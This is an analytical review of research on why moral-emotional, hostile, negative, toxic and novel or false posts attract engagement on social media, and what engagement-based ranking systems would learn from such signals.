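*Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,498 people. Adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more willing to share them. This is the best evidence that the words themselves matter, since an author's popularity or a topic's appeal can't explain the effect. However, participants only reported their intention to share, and didn't have to show the messages to their own friends and followers.

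We also can't tell from the experiments how much of the 13% is causal. Even if all of it is, retweet counts would overstate the effect on an individual viewer, because each retweet shows the post to new people, some of whom retweet it in turn. Suppose each retweet leads to half a further retweet on average. Raising each viewer's chance of retweeting by 6% would then raise the total by 13%. A ranking model that predicts what one viewer will do would learn the 6% effect.

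### Where the effect weakens or reverses

If every added moral-emotional word really multiplied shares by 1.13, a post with five such words would get 84% more shares than one with none, and each further word would increase the gain.

Engagement seems to rise with moral language only up to a point. In *Overuse of Moral Language Dampens Content Engagement on Social Media*, Candia, Atari and colleagues (2022) studied a range of topics on mainstream and extremist platforms. Posts with more moral words drew more engagement until the ratio of moral to other words passed a threshold, after which engagement fell markedly. They call this reversal the "moral penalty". They also found no sign that moral-emotional words drew more engagement than moral words in general, which is hard to reconcile with the 2017 results, where purely moral words had almost no effect.

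If the penalty is real, a ranking model flexible enough to learn the curve would rank a moderately moralized post above a heavily moralized one. That would limit how much moralizing the model rewards in any one post, but not how many moderately moralized posts it puts in a feed.

The effect also varies with the topic. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (Li, Wang and Cao, 2025) analyzed 189,872 posts about 105 events on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. The IRR for moral-emotional words was 1.34 for incidents involving police and other front-line officials, 1.04 for disputes over how the education system is run, and 0.84 for gender-based violence, where these words were associated with fewer reposts. These ratios are for one extra word per 100 characters, so they aren't comparable with the per-word figures from Twitter.

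Li and colleagues propose that moral emotion spreads better when readers can blame a particular person than when the culprit is an institution. That fits the first two topics, but the researchers didn't measure whom readers blamed, and the three topics differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Weibo's moderators may also restrict posts that criticize the system as a whole. The drop for gender-based violence resembles the #MeToo result on Twitter, so both are less likely to be quirks of a single dataset.

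The effect also varied by author. In posts about officials, accounts without Weibo's verification badge gained a lot from moral-emotional words, while verified accounts gained almost nothing. The small positive effect in posts about education came from people who posted repeatedly. Among authors with only one post on the subject, the IRR was about 0.97.

There are signs of similar differences in the United States. PsyPost's *Moral-emotional messages were especially contagious for conservatives in 2016* describes a study of Twitter messages in which conservatives got a larger boost from moral-emotional language than liberals did. The values a message appeals to can matter more than the amount of moral language in it. In an experiment covered by PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*, liberals were less willing to share a message supporting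 abortion rights when it was framed in terms of the sanctity of the family and social order than when it was framed in terms of autonomy and harm.

### Attention and group membership

Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel offer two psychological explanations for moral contagion, and argue that the design of social media amplifies both. The simpler one is that moral-emotional content draws attention in a crowded feed, so more people have the chance to react to it. Burton and colleagues have doubts about the Twitter data, but accept that laboratory work on attention seems to support the effect.

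The other explanation is that people share such posts to support their group and show that they belong to it. Condemning the other side makes one's own side look better by comparison, and doing so publicly shows fellow members that one is loyal. When the target of outrage is a rival party, hostility to that party may explain the sharing better than moral emotion does.

The five experiments give this account partial support. Strong partisans were more willing to share moral-emotional messages, even after the researchers controlled for strength of feeling about the issue. Fellow partisans saw people who shared such messages as more committed to the party, while members of the other party saw them as less open-minded and less worth talking to. But results were mixed when the researchers briefly made people more conscious of their political identity, which is a more direct test of whether identity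 causes sharing.

The finding about strong partisans also makes it less clear that most people share this bias. If committed partisans account for much of the effect, the average increase per word overstates the typical user's bias toward moral-emotional language.

The two explanations predict somewhat different signals. Attention should increase private actions such as clicking and watching, while a wish to display loyalty should mostly increase actions that other people can see. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, used a model to classify the moral emotion in the titles and thumbnails of about 400,000 YouTube videos from Korean and American news channels. In both countries, videos that condemned other people's morality had more views, likes and comments, with the largest difference in comments.

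The extra views suggest that attention plays a part, and the larger effect on comments is consistent with loyalty signalling. But some of those comments may come from people who object to the video. The evidence is also correlational, so Burton and colleagues' warning about confounders applies too.

Petitions let researchers compare sharing a cause with acting on it. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign* describes an analysis of more than a million posts linking to petitions on Change.org. Posts that expressed outrage were more likely to go viral, but they were not associated with more signatures. People may have shared the outrage to show where they stood, or the posts may have mainly reached people who had already signed. Either way, a platform that ranked these posts by predicted shares would favor those that expressed outrage.

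## Hostility toward the other group

Hostility toward a rival party may explain part of the sharing that researchers attribute to moral-emotional words. Psychologists call a person's own group the in-group, a rival group an out-group, and hostility toward a rival group out-group animosity.

### Mentions, criticism and hatred

A post can mention a rival party without criticizing it, or criticize it without expressing hatred. "Senate Republicans will meet on Tuesday" only mentions the party, "the Republican tax plan would raise the deficit" criticizes it, and a post calling Republican voters vermin expresses hatred. Researchers sometimes count one of these and draw conclusions about another.

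Mentions of the other group are the easiest to count. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, matched posts against lists of famous politicians, members of Congress and political labels such as "leftist". A Republican's name counted as an out-group word in a post from a Democrat or a liberal news outlet, and as an in-group word in a post from a Republican or a conservative outlet. This method doesn't distinguish attacks from news reports. One of the most popular posts from liberal outlets, with 82,886 shares, simply announced that President Trump had been impeached.

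To find criticism, someone has to judge how a post treats its target. In *Keep them engaged!*, Bene, Ceron and colleagues had 29 people code European parties' Facebook posts by hand. The coders recorded whether each post was negative, regardless of its target, and whether it referred to dangerous "others", meaning ethnic minorities or political opponents.

Hatred is the hardest to isolate. In *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on hand-labelled Ukrainian posts to recognize hostility toward Russia or Russians. Their definition covers criticism of Russia as well as abuse such as "Russian scumbags", so their results can't separate criticism from hatred. In *Patterns of partisan toxicity and engagement reveal the common structure*, Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues (2024) used software that estimates how likely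 a person is to call a post toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. This measure can miss hatred expressed in polite language.

### What happens when posts name the other side

Rathje and colleagues analyzed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. They controlled for the account's follower count and for whether the post had a link, image or video. On average, each out-group word was associated with a 67% increase in shares. They describe this as an increase in the odds of a share, but their model predicts the logarithm of the number of shares, so the figure is much like an incidence rate ratio of 1.67. The table gives this factor for each of their eight datasets.

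| Accounts | Platform | Shares per in-group word | Shares per out-group word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal news outlets | Twitter | × 1.10 | × 1.46 |
| Liberal news outlets | Facebook | × 1.00 | × 1.57 |
| Conservative news outlets | Twitter | × 1.23 | × 1.29 |
| Conservative news outlets | Facebook | × 1.37 | × 1.35 |
| Democrats in Congress | Twitter | × 0.75 | × 2.13 |
| Democrats in Congress | Facebook | × 1.02 | × 1.58 |
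| Republicans in Congress | Twitter | × 0.85 | × 2.80 |
| Republicans in Congress | Facebook | × 1.20 | × 1.65 |

On average across the eight datasets, in-group words made no clear difference to shares (a factor of 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.22). Each negative word was associated with 14% more shares, each moral-emotional word with 10% more and each positive word with 5% fewer. The increase for an out-group word was 6.7 times as large as for a moral-emotional word. However, adding a name isn't comparable to adding an adjective, because a politician's name usually identifies the subject of a post, while an adjective only affects its tone. A more informative result is that posts naming only the out-group got 2.3 times as many shares as posts naming only the in-group.

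Trump's name alone did not produce the result. When Rathje and colleagues tested the lists separately, the increase was 91% for political labels, 82% for famous politicians and 43% for members of Congress, many of whom are little known.

The gap between in-group and out-group words varies much more than the averages suggest. Conservative news outlets gained about as much from naming their own side as from naming the other. This may be partly because Trump was president for most of the period, so the politician who made the most news counted as in-group for these outlets and out-group for liberal ones. His presidency can't explain why Republicans in Congress gained so much from naming Democrats.

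Facebook's reaction buttons give some indication of how readers felt. Each out-group word was associated with 2.19 times as many "angry" reactions but no clear change in "love" reactions. Each in-group word was associated with 1.57 times as many "love" reactions. On news outlets' posts, out-group words were also associated with more than twice as many "haha" reactions, which suggests that readers enjoyed mocking opponents as well as resenting them.

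These reactions are only indirect evidence that the posts were hostile, because a neutral report that the other party had won a vote could also make readers angry. The study therefore shows that posts about the out-group spread. It makes hostility a plausible reason but does not measure it.

### Politicians' posts and everyone else's

Work that measured the tone of American politicians' posts supports the hostile interpretation. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* found that negative and partisan posts by members of Congress drew considerably more engagement, in some cases more than double the expected number of shares.

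But the people who respond to politicians are an unusual group. *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter* found that the minority who do overwhelmingly prefer politicians from their own side. The average increase per out-group word was 99% for members of Congress but 41% for news outlets, whose audiences are probably less partisan. Hostile posts by ordinary users also come disproportionately from people who care about politics. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* (Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen, 2026) found that hostility was most strongly associated with political interest, political knowledge and online participation.

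The two-party system matters too. In the United States, one party's loss is nearly always the other's gain, and a list of names is enough to sort almost every politician into "us" or "them". Where several parties compete and form coalitions, a rival may later become a partner, so attacking it risks harming a future alliance, and praising one's own party may be a better way to stand out.

Results from Europe are mixed. Bene and colleagues studied 9,703 posts by 68 parties in 12 countries before the 2019 European Parliament election, excluding posts the parties had paid to promote. Negativity was the most consistent predictor of reactions, comments and shares. References to dangerous "others" reliably drew more comments, though some may have come from people who objected. The increases in reactions and shares depended on which posts the researchers included. Posts that appealed to "the people",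 a positive group identity, drew more reactions and shares.

Martin-Gutierrez, Robles Morales and colleagues (2024), in *In-party love spreads more efficiently than out-party hate in online communities*, collected about 41 million tweets from four Spanish election campaigns between 2015 and 2019. They calculated each user's retweets per tweet, then hand-coded samples of users from groups with unusually high or low rates. The widely retweeted groups mostly praised their own parties, while the rarely retweeted ones combined praise with hostility toward opponents. In the April 2019 campaign, however, one widely retweeted right-wing group mostly attacked the Socialists. By November, the same part of the network was mostly praising its own parties. The study compares users rather than posts, and the hostile users also supported more extreme parties, so it can't show whether their hostility or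 their politics kept their retweets low.

Falkenberg and colleagues found that hostile tweets were common but tended to get fewer likes. They used all public tweets from one day in September 2022 and inferred which side users were on from the politicians they retweeted. In all nine countries studied, including the United States, tweets that mentioned an account on the other side were more toxic than tweets that mentioned an ally. The tweets mentioning the other side also got fewer likes in every country except Canada, where the difference was not statistically significant. The most toxic tenth of tweets got fewer likes than the rest in all nine countries, although the result for Germany was not significant.

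The American study and the nine-country study measured different behavior, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Politicians and news outlets mostly post about opponents to a friendly audience, whereas many of the tweets in the nine-country study were addressed to opponents, whose followers had little reason to like those tweets. That study's researchers also counted likes only ten minutes after posting, when at least two-thirds of tweets had none, and Twitter may have shown toxic tweets to fewer people. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that abuse attracts approval everywhere.

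### Solidarity in a crisis

In-group solidarity means praise for one's own group or expressions of unity with it. Kyrychenko and colleagues compared it with hostility in posts from Ukrainian news sources before and after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Before the invasion, their word-count results broadly matched the American pattern. In posts from pro-Ukrainian sources, each Russian name or place was associated with 16% more engagement on Facebook and 23% more on Twitter, while each Ukrainian name or place was associated with 11% more on Facebook and 16% more on Twitter.

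After the invasion, the increases in engagement for Russian words fell to 7% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. Posts expressing solidarity with Ukraine got 92% more engagement on Facebook and 68% more on Twitter, whereas hostility toward Russia was associated with a 1% increase on Facebook and no significant change on Twitter. Solidarity had already outperformed hostility before the invasion, but a study that counted only names would have missed this because naming Russia was associated with a larger increase in engagement than naming Ukraine.

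The researchers chose to measure solidarity after looking at viral posts, so the category may fit their data unusually well. Hostile posts also rose from about 10% to 35% of the Facebook sample, and readers may have stopped noticing them, but solidarity posts doubled to 31% and kept their advantage. The gap was smaller among 148,959 pro-Ukrainian tweets from accounts located in Ukraine, most of which were presumably not news outlets. Solidarity tweets got 14% more engagement, and hostile tweets got 7% more.

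Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues tested the idea in the United States in a preregistered study, *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025). They used GPT-4o to classify 62,118 Facebook posts that politicians, commentators and partisan media published in July 2024, when a gunman shot Donald Trump and, eight days later, Joe Biden ended his re-election campaign. The table shows how much engagement a post with each feature got relative to one without it.

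| Accounts and feature | July 5–12 | July 13–20, after the shooting | July 21–29, after Biden withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, solidarity | 1.36 | 1.53 | 1.26 |
| Conservative, hostility | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| Liberal, solidarity | 1.20 | 1.03 (n.s.) | 1.91 |
| Liberal, hostility | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.79 |

Solidarity became the stronger predictor of engagement for each party after its own crisis, but hostile posts still drew more engagement than other posts in every period. Among liberals, the advantage of hostile posts was largest just after Biden withdrew. Among conservatives, it fell after the shooting, but the drop was not statistically significant. The only significant change in the effect of hostility was its rise among conservatives when the other party was in trouble.

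### Hostility or group identity?

These findings could mean that most people are biased toward hostility itself, or that people pay attention to anything that bears on their group's standing, and circumstances determine whether attacks or praise draw the larger response. The Ukraine findings are the best evidence for the second interpretation, because a fixed taste for hostility should not have almost vanished during a war. Election results also support it. *Winning! Election returns and engagement in social media*, which covers votes in countries including Britain, Argentina and Brazil, found that the winning side's supporters retweeted faster after the result, while the losing side's supporters slowed down.

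These studies fit a general attention to group identity better than a universal taste for hostility. In American party politics, that attention usually favors hostility. But all of the studies are correlational. A stronger test would randomly show people either praise of their own group or attacks on its rival, on the same subject, in both calm and threatening times.

A ranking system would learn different things under the two interpretations. If hostility is the shared bias, its estimated effect should be roughly the same across weeks and countries. If the bias is toward group identity, the effect of naming groups should be more stable than the effect of either hostility or solidarity. A model trained on conservative posts from early July 2024 would have ranked hostile posts slightly above posts expressing solidarity, but a model retrained a week later would have done the reverse. A model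 trained on a whole year would mostly reflect ordinary weeks, so it would rank hostile posts higher in the United States.

The number of posts of each kind and the weight a platform gives each reaction would also affect the feed. Hostility appeared in 24% of the conservative posts that Marks and colleagues collected and solidarity in 8%, so a feed could still contain more hostility than solidarity even when each solidarity post got more engagement. Facebook gave an angry reaction five times the weight of a like in early 2018 and no weight from 2020, according to Kyrychenko and colleagues.

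Under either interpretation, the system needs information about which side each reader is on. Suppose users divide equally between parties A and B and share a neutral post 1.0% of the time. B's supporters share an attack on A 1.5% of the time, and A's supporters share it 0.5% of the time. The overall rate is still 1.0%, so a system that didn't distinguish between the sides would give the attack no advantage. A personalized system would show attacks on A to B's supporters and attacks on B to A's supporters, so everyone would see more hostility.

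Retweets can reveal how users vote, as Falkenberg and colleagues showed, so a system that uses engagement signals doesn't need to ask them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified out-group animosity by 0.24 standard deviations relative to a chronological feed.

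## Negative words and toxic posts

A post attacking the rival party is also negative and often rude, so part of its appeal may have little to do with parties. Researchers have tested this possibility with several measures that are easy to confuse. Negative valence means that a text is unfavorable or unpleasant overall. Anger, fear and sadness are all negative in this sense, but they don't all affect engagement in the same way. Toxicity is rude or hostile speech, which can be cheerful in tone. A headline about a flood that destroyed 200 homes is negative and sad but not toxic.

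### Negative words in headlines

The best-known experimental evidence on valence comes from Upworthy. According to *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021), the site showed randomly assigned visitors different combinations of headline and image for every article and recorded how many people clicked on each. Robertson and colleagues obtained 22,743 of these tests, run from 2013 to 2015, with about 105,000 headline versions.

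Every headline in a test led to the same article, and viewers were randomly assigned to headlines, so neither the importance of the event nor the type of reader can explain why one headline did better. In one test, 0.92% of viewers clicked a headline about being raped at work and silenced by one's boss, while 0.21% clicked a headline that appealed to people who support the troops.

Those two headlines differ in how much they reveal as well as in tone, which shows a limit of the design. The experiments randomly assigned readers to headlines, but editors chose the wording. If editors tended to use negative words in headlines that were also more specific or more intriguing, the estimated effect of negative words would include the effect of those other features. Robertson and colleagues controlled for headline length and reading difficulty, which removes only part of this problem.

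In a headline of average length (about 15 words), the click rate rose 2.3% for each negative word and fell 1.0% for each positive word. The researchers registered both predictions in advance and received the main dataset only after the journal had provisionally accepted their plan, so they couldn't have chosen an analysis to suit the results. Upworthy marketed itself as a positive news outlet. If its readers chose it for that reason, their preference for negative headlines is surprising.

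The result for negative words has held up well on the same data. Matias reports that another team compared 24,333 pairs of similar headlines from the archive and also found that negative emotion words increased clicks. *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"* (Reiss and Roggenkamp, 2025) reproduced both original findings, then replaced the word counts with sentiment scores from two large language models. With these scores, negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive headlines no longer got fewer.

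The dictionary may explain why the penalty for positive words disappeared. The second most common "positive" word in Upworthy's headlines was "pretty", which often means "fairly", as in "pretty strange", so counting positive words partly measures how chatty a headline is. The evidence that people avoid good news is therefore much weaker than the evidence that Upworthy's readers preferred bad news.

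### Sadness, fear and anger

Robertson and colleagues also counted words associated with particular emotions. They expected anger, fear and sadness to increase clicks and joy to reduce them, but only the predictions for sadness and joy were right. An increase of one standard deviation in the proportion of sad words raised the odds of a click by 0.7%. The same increase lowered the odds by 0.9% for joyful words and by 0.7% for fearful words. Angry words made no detectable difference, although the data could not rule out a small effect.

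The result for fear fits poorly with a common explanation of negativity bias, that people attend to bad news because it may warn them of danger. Robertson and colleagues cite evidence that negative news produces stronger physiological reactions than other news. A strong reaction evidently doesn't always lead to a click, and some readers may avoid a headline because it frightens them.

A ranking model trained on these clicks would rank a headline about a heartbreaking loss above one about a looming threat, even though a count of negative words might score them equally.

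### Negativity about a group

*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) used Upworthy's tests to separate negativity from identity language, meaning words that draw attention to social groups. The study analyzed 43,932 headlines that were shown about 164 million times.

| Headline contains | Increase in click rate |
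|---|---|
| Negative language only | 4.3% |
| Identity language only | 5.9% |
| Both | 9.9% |

The separate increases add up to 10.2%, close to the 9.9% for headlines with both features. On average, then, negative language and mentioning a group each attract some clicks, and neither makes the other more effective.

This effect varied widely by target. Negativity about an out-group increased clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about an in-group. Unlike most of the evidence on hostility toward rival parties, these results come from randomized tests and concern clicks. Other people can't see clicks, so a wish to display loyalty can't fully explain the appeal of hostile content. However, the archive's totals don't show which groups the people who clicked belonged to.

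### No average effect across 398 news sites

All of these headline results come from one site. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* reports more than 150,000 headline tests from 398 news platforms worldwide, in which negative wording had no effect on engagement on average. The effect varied greatly between platforms, so negative wording must have raised engagement on some and lowered it on others.

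This is the most serious evidence against the view that most people share a negativity bias. If negative headlines attract some audiences and put off others, a model that could tell them apart would show more negative headlines to the first group and fewer to the second, instead of more to everyone.

The researchers ran five experiments with 8,369 people to find the cause of the variation. In some of them, participants imagined looking for either credible or entertaining news, then rated how likely they were to read articles with various headlines. In one pair of headlines, the first said a city council had "approved" new policing measures, and the second said it had "forced through" a reform despite a local backlash. People looking for credible news tended to see negative language as an attempt to manipulate them, which made them less willing to read the article. For people looking for entertainment,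 the same language could make an article more appealing.

This could reconcile the two sets of headline tests if Upworthy's visitors mostly wanted to be entertained, as its clickbait style suggests. But nobody measured what those visitors wanted, and the experiments recorded what people said they would do in imagined situations, not real clicks. The explanation also fits poorly with Robertson and colleagues' finding that negative words had their strongest effect in Upworthy stories about government and the economy, where readers might be expected to care most about credibility.

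Timing may also be part of the explanation. Upworthy's click rates fell over the period of the tests, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that its style worked best while it was new to readers. The decline makes a result from 2013 to 2015 a weaker guide to what readers click on now, but it doesn't show that negative words in particular lost their appeal, because it concerns headlines in general.

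People within a single audience also differ in their bias toward negative news. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed the choices of roughly 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found that these differences lasted. This finding doesn't show what share of users lean toward negative news.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

Toxic posts are rarer than negative ones, and people often say they dislike them. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested whether toxic posts still keep people engaged. In the summer of 2022, they recruited 742 users, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from 391 randomly chosen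 users for six weeks.

The extension gave each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and hid anything above 0.3, roughly the level at which three people in ten would call a text toxic. This usually took under half a second, and other posts moved up to fill the gap. The extension hid 6.6% of what the platforms tried to show these users on their computers, which lowered the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%. The platforms couldn't detect this, and they kept offering both groups equally toxic content. The mix of topics stayed almost the same, so the results aren't just the effect of seeing less politics.

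In the table, "n.s." means not significant at the 5% level, and a dash means that the researchers did not measure the outcome.

| Change when toxic content was hidden | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the platform | −9% | −1% (n.s.) | −7% |
| Advertisements offered | −27% | −6% (n.s.) | – |
| Clicks to open a post's comments | −24% | −13% | – |
| Reactions, posts and reposts | −10% (n.s.) | +4% (n.s.) | +36% (n.s.) |
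| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments | −30% | −25% | −46% (n.s.) |

Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day. Users also spent about 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, so some of the lost engagement moved elsewhere. If only one platform reduced toxicity, it might therefore lose attention to its competitors.

Users' own writing became less toxic even though the extension never hid any of it, which suggests that toxicity is contagious. A feed that favors toxic posts may therefore increase their number as well as their visibility.

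A revision that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues posted in May 2026 reports the same main effects on time, advertising and users' own toxicity. There are still reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. When the researchers adjusted the margins of error for the similarity between each person's days, the effect on overall engagement was significant only at the 10% level for the three platforms combined, though still at the 5% level for Facebook.

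The researchers also hid no posts from the control group. The platforms had selected the hidden posts partly because they expected the user to engage with them, so hiding a similar number of any posts might have reduced engagement somewhat. The researchers reply that, in an earlier experiment, reducing the amount of like-minded content on Facebook did not change the time people spent there. A more direct check would have been to hide the same number of polite posts, with equal expected engagement, from a third group.

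Engagement fell more among users who had seen an above-average amount of toxic content before the hiding began. Those users may tolerate or enjoy such content more than others, in which case the average effect overstates how much the typical user responds to toxic posts.

### Curiosity about toxic posts

To find out why toxic posts attract engagement, the same researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 American adults. Participants typed out two social media posts as practice for a possible transcription job. In the second post, some people saw a statement of hatred for a racial group, while others saw the same sentence with "Mondays" in place of the racial group. Two other groups saw either a profane insult or the milder "You are very misguided." Everyone could click to view three comments under the post, for no extra pay.

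People who saw a toxic version were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an 18% increase over the average rate of 34%. The researchers interpret this as curiosity. They argue that attention can't explain it, because participants remembered the toxic and milder posts equally well. But participants had just typed the posts out, and at least 98.7% of each group remembered them, so the memory test could hardly have detected a difference in attention.

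The evidence that shocking content makes people look at the replies is stronger than the evidence that rude wording alone does. The hateful post raised the probability of a click by 9.4 percentage points, but it also differed in meaning from its harmless counterpart. Readers may have wanted to see how anyone had responded to open racism, rather than enjoyed the hostile tone. The insults changed the meaning less, and they raised the probability by only 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. Among people who had passed every check that they understood the instructions, the increase was 6.9 points and statistically significant.

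Such clicks are also weak evidence of whether users benefit. Participants found the hateful post less entertaining than the harmless one. But *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which filtering out toxicity worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression.

### Clicking, posting publicly and sending to a friend

An older study seems to contradict the idea that bad news spreads best. Berger and Milkman's *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012) examined nearly 7,000 New York Times articles published over three months. Positive articles were more likely than negative ones to make the newspaper's most emailed list, even after the researchers accounted for where and for how long the site had featured each article.

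Berger and Milkman attribute much of the variation to arousal, the degree to which an emotion activates the body. Articles that evoked awe, anger or anxiety, which are high-arousal emotions, were emailed more, while articles that evoked sadness, a low-arousal emotion, were emailed less. In their Scientific American article, *The Secret to Online Success*, they rank awe above anger and anger above sadness.

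The emotional pattern for emails is almost the opposite of the one for Upworthy's clicks.

| Feature | Clicks on Upworthy headlines | Emails of New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | Fewer by word count, no reduction by language-model score | More |
| Sadness | More | Fewer |
| Anger | No clear effect | More |
| Fear or anxiety | Fewer | More |

One interpretation is that each action encodes its own bias. A click is private, so it can reflect curiosity that people wouldn't want to make public. People email articles to someone they know, so they may prefer ones that will please or astonish that person. Robertson and colleagues similarly distinguish clicking from public sharing, in which people also consider their reputation and the groups they belong to.

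Timing may also explain the difference, because people click before they read an article and email it afterwards. A sad headline can make someone want to know what happened, and the full story can then leave them too deflated to share it. The two studies also had different audiences and measured different things. Robertson and colleagues counted emotional words in headlines, while Berger and Milkman studied the emotions that whole articles evoked. The table is therefore consistent with clicking and emailing reflecting different biases, but it isn't enough to establish that they do.

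Public sharing seems to favor arousal, as emailing does, but without the advantage that positive articles had in emails. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the pattern in its title, though the results differed between news sites and between platforms. Among political articles, users were especially inclined to share negative ones about opposing groups. Stanford HAI's *The Data Behind Your Doom Scroll* describes research in which news posts that were both negative and high in arousal were the most likely to go viral. Such posts also spread more over time among politically balanced outlets, which one of the researchers attributes to those outlets copying biased ones to get more engagement.

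Rathje and colleagues found that shares rose 14% with each negative word, about six times the rise in clicks on Upworthy. The figure for shares is correlational and includes resharing by new viewers, so the gap doesn't mean that people are six times as biased when they share.

Moral language also seems to affect clicks and retweets differently, though the difference isn't clear-cut. On Upworthy, a one-standard-deviation increase in the proportion of moral words lowered the odds of a click by about 2.4%, whereas posts with moral-emotional words usually get more retweets. But purely moral words made little difference to retweets in the 2017 Twitter study, and Robertson and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that headlines expressing outrage got more clicks. Clicking and retweeting may differ mainly in how people respond to moral words without emotion.

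The toxicity experiment allows a better comparison because it measured different actions by the same people on the same platform. On Twitter, users in the treatment group were offered about as many feed posts as before, but they opened 13% fewer comment sections, which is a private action. Their public reactions, posts and reposts did not clearly change. The margin of error for this public activity runs from a 5% fall to a 14% rise, so it excludes a drop as large as 13%. This supports the view that toxicity attracts people's private attention more than their public approval. The comparison is less informative on Facebook, where users scrolled through about a quarter fewer feed posts. That could account for nearly all of the 24% fall in clicks there.

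The response to negative content also depends on who posts it. Negative posts by members of Congress drew more shares, while the most toxic tweets from users in general drew fewer likes. Part of that difference must come from comparing negativity with toxicity and shares with likes. Still, a system that uses the author's identity could learn to promote an insult from a senator and demote the same insult from a private citizen.

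The weights in a ranking formula therefore affect which emotional posts rank higher. Extra weight on opening a post's comments would probably help toxic posts more than extra weight on likes would. More weight on private sends might help awe-inspiring posts, but it would also help posts that make readers angry or anxious if people send posts to friends today for the same reasons they emailed newspaper articles.

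## Novelty, surprise and falsehood

Novelty depends on the reader as well as the post, unlike an insult or a sad word, which is in the text for everyone who reads it. Novelty is how much a post differs from what a person has recently seen, so the same story can be new to one user and stale to another. Surprise is a reaction to something unexpected. A report on a drainage scheme may be unlike anything else in someone's feed and still not surprise them, while an upset in a sport they follow every day may surprise them even though the subject is familiar.

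A claim is false if it doesn't match the facts, whether or not it is new or surprising. A true report of a volcanic eruption can be both new and surprising, and a hoax that someone sees for the tenth time is still false but no longer new. The best-known study of false news proposes novelty as a reason for its spread, but a count of shares doesn't show whether people responded to novelty, surprise or falsehood.

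### True and false rumors on Twitter

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) examined about 126,000 rumor cascades that some 3 million people spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is an original tweet and all its retweets, so ten people who independently post the same rumor start ten cascades. The researchers searched for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, then collected the tweet each reply answered and all of that tweet's retweets. The sites agreed 95–98% of the time on whether a story was true, false or mixed.

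True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. After controlling for the original author's account age, activity, verified status, and follower and following counts, the researchers estimated that users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. The 70% figure comes from a logistic regression, which estimates odds, so the increase in probability may be smaller.

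Popular accounts don't explain the difference, because people who spread false news had fewer followers than people who spread true news. Bots don't either, since they accelerated true and false news about equally. Ranking is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Twitter's feed was chronological for most of the period.

These figures mostly describe the exceptional stories that spread widely. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, reused the data and had to exclude 84,221 cascades, about two-thirds of the total, because nobody had retweeted them. True rumors were also more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades, a form of reach that comparing single cascades misses.

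The sample also leaves out most accurate reporting, because fact-checkers choose claims that seem important or doubtful. To see whether this selection created the gap, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check 13,240 cascades from 2016 that no fact-checking organization had examined. The students agreed on 90% of them, and among those, false stories again spread further, so the fact-checkers' choices probably didn't produce the result. But a rumor-detection algorithm had selected the new stories, so the test still compared false rumors with true ones rather than with ordinary news.

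By contrast, an earlier study of about 4,000 Facebook rumors found that true rumors got more shares each than false ones, while the depth of their sharing chains hardly differed. Vosoughi and colleagues reply that the study had a smaller sample and did not cover the rise of false news after 2013.

### From novelty to sharing

To measure novelty, the researchers selected about 5,000 users who had retweeted true or false rumors. They then sampled about 25,000 tweets that had reached those users in the 60 days before the retweet. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, described each tweet as a mix of 200 topics. The further a rumor's mix was from the mix in the user's earlier tweets, the more novel it was. One of the three measures of this distance was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which in its standard form is

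D = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

pₖ is the share of topic k in the rumor, and qₖ is its share in the earlier tweets. D is zero if the two mixes match. With only two topics, D would be about 1.76 for a rumor that is 90% about the first topic and a user whose earlier tweets were 10% about it.

False rumors were more novel than true ones on all three measures. However, a topic model detects unfamiliar subjects better than unexpected claims. A report that a senator is in hospital and a hoax that the senator has died there would get similar scores, because they use many of the same words.

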